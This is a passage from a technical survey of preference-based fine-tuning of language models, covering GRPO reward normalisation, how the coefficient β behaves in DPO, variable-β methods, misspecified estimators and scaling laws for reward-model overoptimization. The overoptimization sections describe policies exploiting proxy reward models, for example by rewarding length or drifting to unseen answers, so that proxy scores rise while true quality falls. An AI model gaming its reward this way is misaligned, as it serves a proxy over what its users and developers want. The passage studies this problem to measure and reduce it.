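Without GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation, the model learned to call tools about as well as with it but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The ranges of the two rewards suggest a more specific cause. A correct format adds 1 point, while correctness can vary by 6, so the correctness reward can dominate the raw sum. When all four answers in a group are equally correct but differ in format, the division scales the format difference up to a standard deviation of 1. Putting the two rewards on the same scale beforehand might have avoided the failure without the division, but the experiment didn't test this. The 0% result is therefore strong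 evidence that the relative scale of the rewards matters, and weaker evidence that the division helps when there is only one reward.

GDPO also did better than GRPO on maths when a second reward encouraged answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 29.8% on AIME, a competition benchmark, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit. After training with GRPO, it scored 23.1% and exceeded the limit in 10.8% of answers. With GDPO, it scored 29.4% and exceeded the limit in 6.5%. For larger models, the two methods were often within a point of each other on easier benchmarks.

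Normalising each reward separately doesn't determine how much weight each should have. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, raising GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GDPO also has the weakness that Li and colleagues identified. If one of its rewards came from a noisy model and barely varied within a group, normalising that reward separately would enlarge its errors too.

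### When subtracting the mean changes the objective

Subtracting the group's mean is harmless only if each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. A diversity reward does not meet this condition, because it depends on the other answers in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with such rewards, GRPO favours answers that lower the rewards of the others.

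Suppose two sampled answers each have a quality of 0.8 and receive a bonus of 1 if they differ. Two different answers both score 1.8, and two identical ones both score 0.8. After subtracting the mean, all the advantages are zero, so the bonus has no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation can't restore it. In a group of G answers, the average GRPO update gives a bonus of this kind only

(G − 2) / (2(G − 1))

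of the weight that would maximise the group's total reward. This share is 0 for two answers, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it always stays below one half.

Their alternative, Team-GRPO, rewards each answer according to how much it changes the group's average reward. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model with each method on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions, and rewarded it for matching the distribution of people's answers. Both methods used two samples per question and no division. GRPO converged on the majority answer, which raised the squared error from 0.20 before training to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

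Darling multiplies quality by diversity, so its reward also depends on the group. It still increased the number of distinct answers in Li and colleagues' experiments, which used groups of eight. At that size, part of the diversity signal remains after normalisation. Using a similar reward, Gao and colleagues found that Team-GRPO outscored GRPO on a combined measure of quality and variety by 1.16 points with two answers per group and by 0.56 with eight.

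## What the coefficient β does in DPO

In the derivation of DPO, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. Let Δ be how much training has changed the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers:

Δ = log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − log(π₀(chosen)/π₀(rejected))

DPO's loss on a pair of answers is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much more the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen, relative to the reference model, than that of the rejected answer. If 75% of raters prefer one answer, the best fit has βΔ = 1.10, so Δ is 2.2 at β = 0.5, 11 at β = 0.1 and 110 at β = 0.01. The same preference data therefore moves the model further from the reference model when β is smaller, which is why developers usually treat β as the strength of the KL penalty.

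This reading describes the optimum, which training may not reach. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β also sets the size of each update. At a fixed learning rate, a very small β can leave the policy almost unchanged.

### Why comparisons determine only λ/s

The optimal RLHF policy satisfies r(chosen) − r(rejected) = λΔ. Putting this into the logistic link with noise scale s gives

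p = σ(λΔ/s) = σ(βΔ), where β = λ/s

Only the ratio of λ to s affects the loss. A KL coefficient of 0.1 with s = 1 and a coefficient of 0.2 with s = 2 both give β = 0.1 and therefore the same trained policy. If β = 0.05 works better than β = 0.1, the raters may be noisier than assumed, or a weaker KL penalty may suit the task. Kruzhilov points out that trying several values of β can't separate these two explanations. Telling them apart requires an outside measure of the reward's scale.

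With λ fixed, β should be smaller when raters are noisier. If 75% of raters choose A, its lead in score is 1.10 when the noise scale s is 1 and 2.20 when s is 2. The doubled lead justifies twice the shift in the policy, and halving β produces that shift.

### β as a learning rate

The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has magnitude

β · σ(−βΔ)

At the start, Δ is zero and the magnitude is β/2. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first update a tenth as large. Kruzhilov measured the first gradients in runs whose β differed by up to a factor of 20. The gradients agreed to within about 2% after each was divided by its β.

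The second factor, σ(−βΔ), has the opposite effect because it shrinks more slowly as Δ grows when β is small. The gradient is at first smaller with β = 0.01 than with β = 0.1, but both are about 0.004 at Δ = 31, and beyond that point β = 0.01 gives the larger gradient.

The factor β also appears under the probit link and in most variants of DPO, including SimPO. IPO has the reverse problem, where a smaller λ makes the first updates larger because the first gradient is proportional to 1/λ.

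### Where training stops

Suppose updates on a pair become negligible once the gradient falls below some size τ. This threshold stands for several things that end learning in practice: noise in the updates, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for Δ gives the stopping margin

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is at most 2τ, the first gradient, β/2, is no higher than the threshold τ, and the policy never moves. Kruzhilov calls this the dead zone. When β is above 2τ, the stopping margin first rises with β and then falls. It peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ, where v = β/τ − 1 satisfies log v = 1 + 1/v, which gives v ≈ 3.6.

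The table uses τ = 0.0006, roughly Kruzhilov's estimate for one set of runs. The last column gives 1 − τ/β, the chosen answer's predicted win probability under the implicit rewards when training stops.

| β | β/τ | Stopping margin Δ* | Predicted win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.0018 | 3 | 385 | 67% |
| 0.0028 | 4.6 | 464 | 78% |
| 0.006 | 10 | 366 | 90% |
| 0.03 | 50 | 130 | 98% |
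| 0.3 | 500 | 21 | 99.8% |

With a large β, training fits each label almost perfectly, but a small change in the policy is enough to do so.

The formula applies to a single pair that always gets the same label. If 75% of raters prefer one answer and 25% the other, their gradients partly cancel, and the average gradient at the start is only β/4. The dead zone would then extend to 4τ. The threshold also depends on the learning rate. In Kruzhilov's model, doubling the learning rate halves τ, which halves the value of β at the peak, so the peak depends on the training setup as much as on the data.

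### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons. All runs used SGD with the same learning rate. The table shows some of the 14 values of β, each at the epoch with the best validation result. The KL divergence is the average per token.

| β | KL per token | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
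| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

The policy changed most when β was between 0.0025 and 0.003. Cutting β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the KL divergence from 0.54 to 0.83, but cutting β further to 0.0005 almost stopped the policy from changing.

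The simple model gets the shape of the curve right but not the details. Its dead zone ends at about β = 0.0012, yet the run at β = 0.001 moved further from the reference than the run at β = 0.02, so training evidently slows gradually near the boundary. The predicted margin at the peak is also about three times the measured average, and Kruzhilov had to scale the whole curve by 0.35 to fit the data. The location of the peak doesn't count as a successful prediction, because Kruzhilov estimated τ from it. A separate fit to the shape of the curve gave a value of τ only 6% higher, but it used the same runs.

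At β = 0.003 and above, a range that includes DPO's default of 0.1, a smaller β meant more movement, as is usually assumed. "HelpSteer2-Preference" used values as low as 0.001, chosen by search. These would lie below the β at which movement peaked here, but the peak would be elsewhere with a different learning rate or optimiser.

### Equal losses from different policies

The loss depends only on the product βΔ. A policy with Δ = 100 trained at β = 0.01 has the same loss, 0.313, as a policy with Δ = 50 trained at β = 0.02, although the first has changed the log-probability gap twice as much.

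Kruzhilov produced such a case on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. One set of runs used β = 0.01 and the other β = 0.02 with half the learning rate, so the product of β and the learning rate was the same. Early in training, Δ then grows at about the same speed in both. The run with the larger β slows down first, and the other catches up in βΔ by moving further. These are averages over four runs after six epochs:

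| Measure | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, strict, per prompt | 78.2% | 79.8% |

IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions. The two policies had nearly identical losses, but one moved three times as far as the other and had a win rate 14 points lower. A developer choosing β by validation loss would have had no reason to prefer the better policy. The learning rates also differed, so the experiment doesn't show that β alone caused the gap.

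Other pairs of runs behaved roughly the same way. On HelpSteer3, two runs with almost the same validation loss differed tenfold in KL divergence. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the losses differed by up to 0.03 during training and the KL divergences by a factor of two to three. Keeping the product of β and the learning rate fixed therefore often makes the losses coincide, but not always. To compare runs, Kruzhilov calculates a validation loss with β set to 1 for every policy. This loss falls whenever the policy widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

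### The rescaled loss

Dividing DPO's loss by β removes the extra factor from the gradient. Kruzhilov also subtracts a constant so that the loss starts at zero:

loss = (1/β) · log((1 + exp(−βΔ))/2)

The gradient's magnitude is now σ(−βΔ), which starts at 0.5 for every β. The best policy is the same as before, because multiplying a loss by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't move its minimum. With τ now the threshold for this gradient, the stopping margin becomes

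Δ* = (1/β) · log((1 − τ)/τ)

It falls steadily as β rises, with no dead zone and no peak, so β once again behaves as the usual reading suggests.

As β approaches zero, the loss approaches the linear function −Δ/2. Training then pushes the answers in every pair apart equally hard, however far apart they already are, and only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves. Kruzhilov's runs at β = 0 were less stable than those with a positive β.

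With SGD, the rescaled loss produces the same updates as the standard loss if the developer multiplies the learning rate by β. Over eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, length-controlled win rates averaged 54.7% with the standard loss and 55.5% with the rescaled one, and no benchmark showed a significant difference. The rescaled loss is more convenient because a developer can change β without also changing the learning rate, and because its value differs between policies that have moved by different amounts. In the UltraFeedback comparison, for example, final training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02.

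### What Adam hides

Most language-model training uses AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Multiplying every gradient by β scales the average and the estimate by the same factor, so β cancels. β fails to cancel only when the gradients are so small that a constant in the divisor, normally 10⁻⁸, dominates.

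Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, this constant halves the step when β is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about 10⁻⁵ for a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on Anthropic's data. Both thresholds fall steeply as gradients grow during training. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, policies with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference, while one with β = 0.001 learned normally.

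Few developers use coefficients that small, so the dead zone matters mainly for SGD. With AdamW and β between 0.01 and 0.2, the learning-rate effect is barely noticeable. The comparability problem remains with any optimiser because it comes from the loss. Kruzhilov's evidence also comes only from models of up to 4 billion parameters, all trained with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights. Several points in the HelpSteer3 sweep are based on one or two runs.

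Adam can cancel β only when all pairs share it. If β differs between pairs, those with a larger β have more influence on the combined gradient.

### Varying β during training

Three methods replace the fixed β with one that varies. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the earliest, β-DPO, and introduces another, ε-DPO. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assigns a β to each preference pair before training starts.

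| Method | Signal | Where β is higher |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Average gap in implicit reward across a batch | Batches with large gaps |
| SP²DPO | Language models' ratings of each pair | Pairs with a large, certain difference in quality |
| ε-DPO | Whether a slightly different β would separate the answers better | Pairs that the policy finds confusing |

**β-DPO** starts from the idea that a model learns little from a pair with a large gap in implicit reward. It raises β in such cases to keep the policy near the reference. According to Lee and colleagues, it adjusts β for whole batches because adjusting it for individual pairs failed, and its results depend on how the training code splits the batches. Its reported length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 43.4% with Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 40.3% for DPO. Rho's results also suggest that β-DPO improves on DPO, since Rho's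 method beat β-DPO by much less than it beat DPO.

**SP²DPO** asks language models to rate how large the difference in quality is and how confident they are that the label is right, each from 0 to 1. The coefficient is

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

A serious factual error might have a size of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, which gives β = 0.22. A doubtful difference in style might have a size of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.5, which gives β = 0.06. The full version uses three models with three prompts each, for a total of about 540,000 ratings of 59,960 pairs.

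He et al. want important pairs to shape the policy more strongly. They describe a small β as keeping the policy close to the reference, which is the reverse of the usual reading. Their description is right early in training, because at Δ = 0 a pair with β = 0.3 pushes the policy ten times as hard as one with β = 0.03. But the push from the β = 0.3 pair weakens sooner, and it becomes the weaker one once Δ passes about 10. For a 75% preference, the optimal Δ is 3.7 at β = 0.3 and 37 at β = 0.03. They prove that no fixed weight on each pair's loss can reproduce the way β changes the loss's shape.

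The formula β = λ/s supports only the half of their rule that concerns confidence. A confident judgement suggests a small s, and so a larger β. But a large difference in quality should produce a large shift in the policy, and a larger β makes the target shift smaller.

He and colleagues compared SP²DPO with DPO at the best of three fixed coefficients, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

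| Model | Random β per pair | Best fixed β | SP²DPO, all ratings combined | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.4% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral 7B | – | 32.6% | – | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% | 34.8% | 34.2% | 34.2% |

The best version beat DPO on two of the four models, by 1.07 and 0.10 points, but the researchers picked it by its score on the same benchmark, which favours it. The combined ratings, which need no such choice, scored below DPO on all three models for which He and colleagues report them. They beat random coefficients from the same range, so the ratings probably carry some useful information. The lowest fixed coefficient tested was 0.1, whereas SP²DPO could use values as low as 0.03, so a lower fixed value might also have done better.

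**ε-DPO** estimates what the current policy would look like if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. Training extra models would take too much compute, so Lee and colleagues use the exponential solution, in which log-ratios grow in proportion to 1/β. They move the policy's score for each possible next token slightly further from the reference's score to imitate a smaller β, or slightly closer to imitate a larger one. Computing the DPO loss already produces both sets of scores. If the chosen answer's advantage over the rejected one grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller β, and if it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the larger one. Otherwise the pair keeps the current β. The average of these choices becomes the starting β for the next step.

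If the calculation used the probabilities of whole answers, the test would depend only on the sign of Δ, because a smaller β multiplies Δ by a number slightly above 1, which helps the chosen answer exactly when Δ is positive. Working token by token adds a correction for how far the policy has already moved along each answer. Lee and colleagues found that the pairs given a larger β had smaller average gaps in implicit reward. ε-DPO thus strengthens the gradient on pairs that the policy still confuses, while β-DPO does the opposite.

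| Method | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% | 35.6% | 17.2% |

Lee and colleagues took the scores of the other methods from earlier papers, so small differences in setup could explain part of the gain. In a second experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's data with four starting values of β. ε-DPO's best win rate exceeded DPO's, and it reached a given win rate with less KL divergence than TR-DPO, which periodically updates the reference policy. Because the starting β changes at every step, some of the gain could come from a gradual drift in β across all pairs, which a simple schedule might reproduce.

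β-DPO and SP²DPO both raise β for large differences, but the first aims to restrain the policy and the second to push it harder. Each relies on one of β's two effects. Their benchmark gains therefore don't settle which pairs should have a larger β.

### When the policy can't express the reward

Azar and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF share an optimum under certain conditions, but their proofs assume the policy can assign any probability to any answer. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so changing one answer's probability changes others. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study what happens when no setting of the weights makes the implicit reward match the true reward.

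They prove that DPO then finds the implicit reward whose predicted win probabilities are closest to the true ones, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result can therefore depend on which pairs raters saw, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Their example has three answers with true scores of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to

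e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1

The reference model has θ = 0, so all three answers are equally likely. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO learns that the first is better by 1 point and sets θ = 1/β, which makes the best answer rarer. The table gives the results for β = λ = 1. Each DPO row assumes that only the named pair appears in the data.

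| Policy | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, first answer against third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, first answer against second | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true scores | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

RLHF searches the same restricted set of policies, but it looks for the one with the best balance of score and KL penalty. The reference policy is in that set and has no penalty, so if the scores are correct, RLHF can't end up with a lower average score than the reference. DPO can, because it minimises errors in predicted win probabilities. In the second row, a larger β makes the damage smaller but can't remove it, since 1/β is positive for every β.

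The comparison favours RLHF by assuming that its reward model fits the scores well, though that model is also a network and may fit them badly. Even so, the comparison shows a difference between the methods that doesn't depend on noisy labels or poor optimisation.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a separate adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty steers these numbers towards changes in the reward that would leave RLHF's policy unchanged, at least when the policy stays close to the reference. The numbers can then account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent.

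Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also beat DPO in every comparison on two smaller models, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one comparison. These large gains don't prove that the policy's limits caused DPO's weaker results, because AuxDPO's extra numbers also let the model fit wrong or unusual labels without changing the policy. The main comparisons leave out two-stage RLHF, the method that AuxDPO is supposed to approximate.

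### When the reference strongly favours the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine the reference policy instead. They argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the optimal RLHF policy makes every preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. This requires

log(π₀(chosen)/π₀(rejected)) > −(r(chosen) − r(rejected))/λ

In the earlier example, 75% of raters prefer A, but the reference gives A 10% of the time and B 90%. The condition then holds only if λ is below 0.5.

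RLHF and DPO still have the same optimum in this case, so the algebra doesn't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods have different objectives. At λ = β = 1, RLHF's optimum and DPO's minimum both have Δ = 1.10, so both methods give A 25% of the time. DPO's substitution works for any reference that gives both answers some probability. The condition determines whether the shared optimum gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

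Meng and colleagues found that the rejected answer can stay more likely even in pairs that DPO's implicit rewards rank correctly. Yang and colleagues add that the gradient weakens before the chosen answer becomes the more likely one. How much it weakens depends on β. In the example, with β = 0.1, the factor σ(−βΔ) that scales the gradient falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.45 when the two answers are equally likely. If the reference's log-probability gap were −50, the factor would fall to 0.007 at the same β.

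At β = 0.1, a 75% preference can overcome a reference model that makes the rejected answer up to 59,049 times as likely as the preferred one. Larger gaps are plausible for long answers, since two 200-token answers need an average difference of only 0.055 in log-probability per token to exceed that limit.

Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which subtracts a margin from βΔ inside the DPO loss. The margin is a constant times

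1/π₀(chosen) + 1/π₀(rejected)

so it is larger when the reference finds the answers unlikely. Taken literally, this produces enormous margins for long answers, whose probabilities are minute. A second version sets a minimum gap γ between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Its margin is approximately β times the amount by which the reference falls short of γ. For pairs below the minimum, the reference's terms then cancel, leaving approximately

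loss = −log σ(β · (log(π(chosen)/π(rejected)) − γ))

This resembles SimPO's loss without the averaging over tokens. The policy must now give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, but the reference model no longer limits how far the policy can move on the pairs where the two models disagree most.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6%, DPO 28.9% and SimPO 30.0%. CPO's 90% confidence interval on Arena-Hard lies just above DPO's but overlaps SimPO's, so there is moderate evidence that CPO improves on DPO and weak evidence that it improves on SimPO's fixed margin.

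## Overoptimization and what the mapping can do about it

To measure overoptimization, researchers have to compare the learned score with true quality throughout training. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges.

### The gold-model experiment

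The stand-in, or gold model, had 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as the truth. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N sampling.

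The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score's gain:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Under best-of-N, the gain initially rises with slope a, and b determines how soon it starts to decline. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) with a value of a²/(4b), so halving b doubles the largest possible gain. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is 5.9, and then found that it held up to N = 60,000, where the divergence is 10.

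Larger proxies had a smaller b. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient λ, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence from the starting policy but left the gold score unchanged. A larger λ made the policy stop earlier on the same gold-score curve, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

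Multiplying all scores by a constant is equivalent to changing λ, so by this result it would also only select a point on the curve. Raising the curve requires a differently shaped reward or a better reward model. Overoptimization has remained a problem since 2022. In course slides, Lambert describes a recurring pattern in RLHF runs in which the training reward climbs while downstream results peak and then decline.

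### Wrong order and wrong distances

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, but its gold score still fell, so the proxies must have ranked some worse answers above better ones.

The exponential rule leads to a similar conclusion for RLHF. Differentiating the average true quality of the optimal policy's answers with respect to 1/λ gives

rate of change = covariance(true quality, score)

where the covariance is over the answers that the policy currently gives to a prompt. If the scores rank every answer correctly, this covariance can't be negative, however distorted the distances between scores are. Lowering λ then never reduces quality on that prompt. Quality starts to fall once the higher-scoring answers among those the policy gives tend to be the worse ones.

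Random ranking errors don't necessarily cause a decline. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so the policy keeps improving, though less than its score does. They attribute the actual decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

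Wrong distances between scores can make a ranking error more harmful. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers equally often, and the reward model scores a padded answer above a better, more concise one. The table compares the raw score at two values of λ with a bounded reward, σ(score), at λ = 0.25. The sigmoid's slope at zero is 0.25, so small score differences near zero have about the same effect under the bounded reward at λ = 0.25 as under the raw score at λ = 1.

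| | True quality | Score | Raw score, λ = 1 | Raw score, λ = 4.6 | Sigmoid, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answer | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 11% | 7% |
| Concise answer | 3 | 4 | 1.8% | 26% | 45% |
| Padded answer | 2 | 8 | 98.2% | 63% | 48% |
| Average true quality | | | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.32 |
| KL divergence | | | 1.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With the raw score, no value of λ raises average quality above 2.10. With the sigmoid, average quality reaches 2.32 at the KL divergence that the raw score gives with λ = 4.6, because the sigmoid shrinks the padded answer's lead over the concise one from 4 points to 0.02. But the padded answer is still more common than the concise one, and no increasing function can change that. As λ approaches zero, the model produces only the padded answer under either reward, and average quality approaches 2.

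Bounding the reward can therefore shrink an exaggerated gap between high-scoring answers, but it can't correct a wrong ranking. And if the answer with a score of 8 really were that good, the sigmoid would remove most of the lead it deserved. The example makes bounding look good because its only error is among the highest scores. In the experiments with PAR, bounding prevented a collapse but didn't raise the best win rate.

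### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and its policy generates no new answers during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it overoptimizes anyway. They compared DPO with IPO and with SLiC, a similar method that uses a hinge loss. If Δ is how much training has changed the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers, the losses are

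| Method | Loss | Once βΔ exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | Keeps widening the gap, at a slowing rate |
| IPO | (βΔ − 1)² | Pulls the gap back |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βΔ) | Stops pushing |

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

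Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. A smaller β let the policy move further. The optimiser, RMSProp, largely cancels β's effect on the size of the updates, so these runs shouldn't show the reversal that Kruzhilov found at very small β with SGD. Most small-β runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter models reached their best win rate within the first quarter of an epoch, then got worse while the divergence kept growing.

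The formula that Gao and colleagues found for PPO also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. A quadratic function of the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their formula, so the data aren't enough to choose between the two.

Changing the shape of the loss therefore doesn't eliminate overoptimization by itself, although IPO was less prone to it than the other two methods. At the same β, IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. This is partly because IPO has a finite target, so the same β doesn't restrain every method equally.

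Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost immediately. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. This may explain the difference from the gold-model experiment, where policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same proxy and peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

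Smaller models also relied more on simple features. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger models. Length was also a better predictor when β kept the policy close to the reference. A penalty on length changed the curve of win rate against KL divergence, but the policy still overoptimized.

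A developer would have trouble spotting the decline from training statistics. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit rewards ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues trace overoptimization to answers that the data don't cover. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody sees a third answer, C. If the reference policy gives all three equally often, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy gives A and B the same probability. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time therefore has the same loss as one that gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. IPO and SLiC have the same problem because their losses also depend only on the gap between A and B.

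A reward model trained on these labels would also have to extrapolate C's score. But RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so moving 98% of the probability to C would incur a penalty of 0.99λ. That move would improve the objective only if the reward model scored C high enough to outweigh the penalty.

In a small test, Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. At values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, all three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy results, which fits the idea that many policies minimise the loss.

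### How much improvement the data can support

If the reward model's ranking limits the policy, more comparisons should raise the peak. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

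√min(log M, K)

Their model treats each possible answer's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution, here with a standard deviation of 1. A prompt makes a random fraction f of all answers suitable, and the policy chooses among those after seeing the comparisons. Its average gain over the reference policy then satisfies

gain ≤ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2fM)))

The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average when N is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the policy has information about at most that many draws. The KL budget sets a separate limit. Choosing the best of N answers requires a KL divergence of about log N, so a budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers.

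The proof bounds the gain once for each limit. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward, so the reward of its answer is normally distributed. A standard inequality limits how much an average can rise when the distribution moves by a KL divergence of K. For every positive t,

gain ≤ K/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K).

For the second limit, an answer that appears in no comparison has an average expected reward, so choosing it brings no expected gain. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum among the suitable answers that appear, or zero if there are none. On average, at most 2fM suitable answers appear. Bounding their maximum gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2fM) in place of K.

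Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which reveals their full order. The number of ranked answers grows only as √M, and log √M is half of log M, so for large M and K the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. If the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, the construction ranks answers by the share of comparisons each one wins, which is its Borda score among those answers. The loss from ranking errors disappears as M grows, so noise changes only the constant in front of the square root.

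Because of the logarithm, further improvement takes far more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4, and another tenfold increase adds about 9%. The theory also suggests letting the KL budget K grow with log M, so ten times as much data would justify raising K by about 2.3.

The bound explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. In the construction, each answer's score is its expected true reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected score then equals its expected true reward, so raising the expected score also raises the expected true reward. A decline requires a reward model whose scores differ from these expectations.

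### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and drew 300 pairs of answers for each, for up to 300,000 comparisons. For evaluation, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts.

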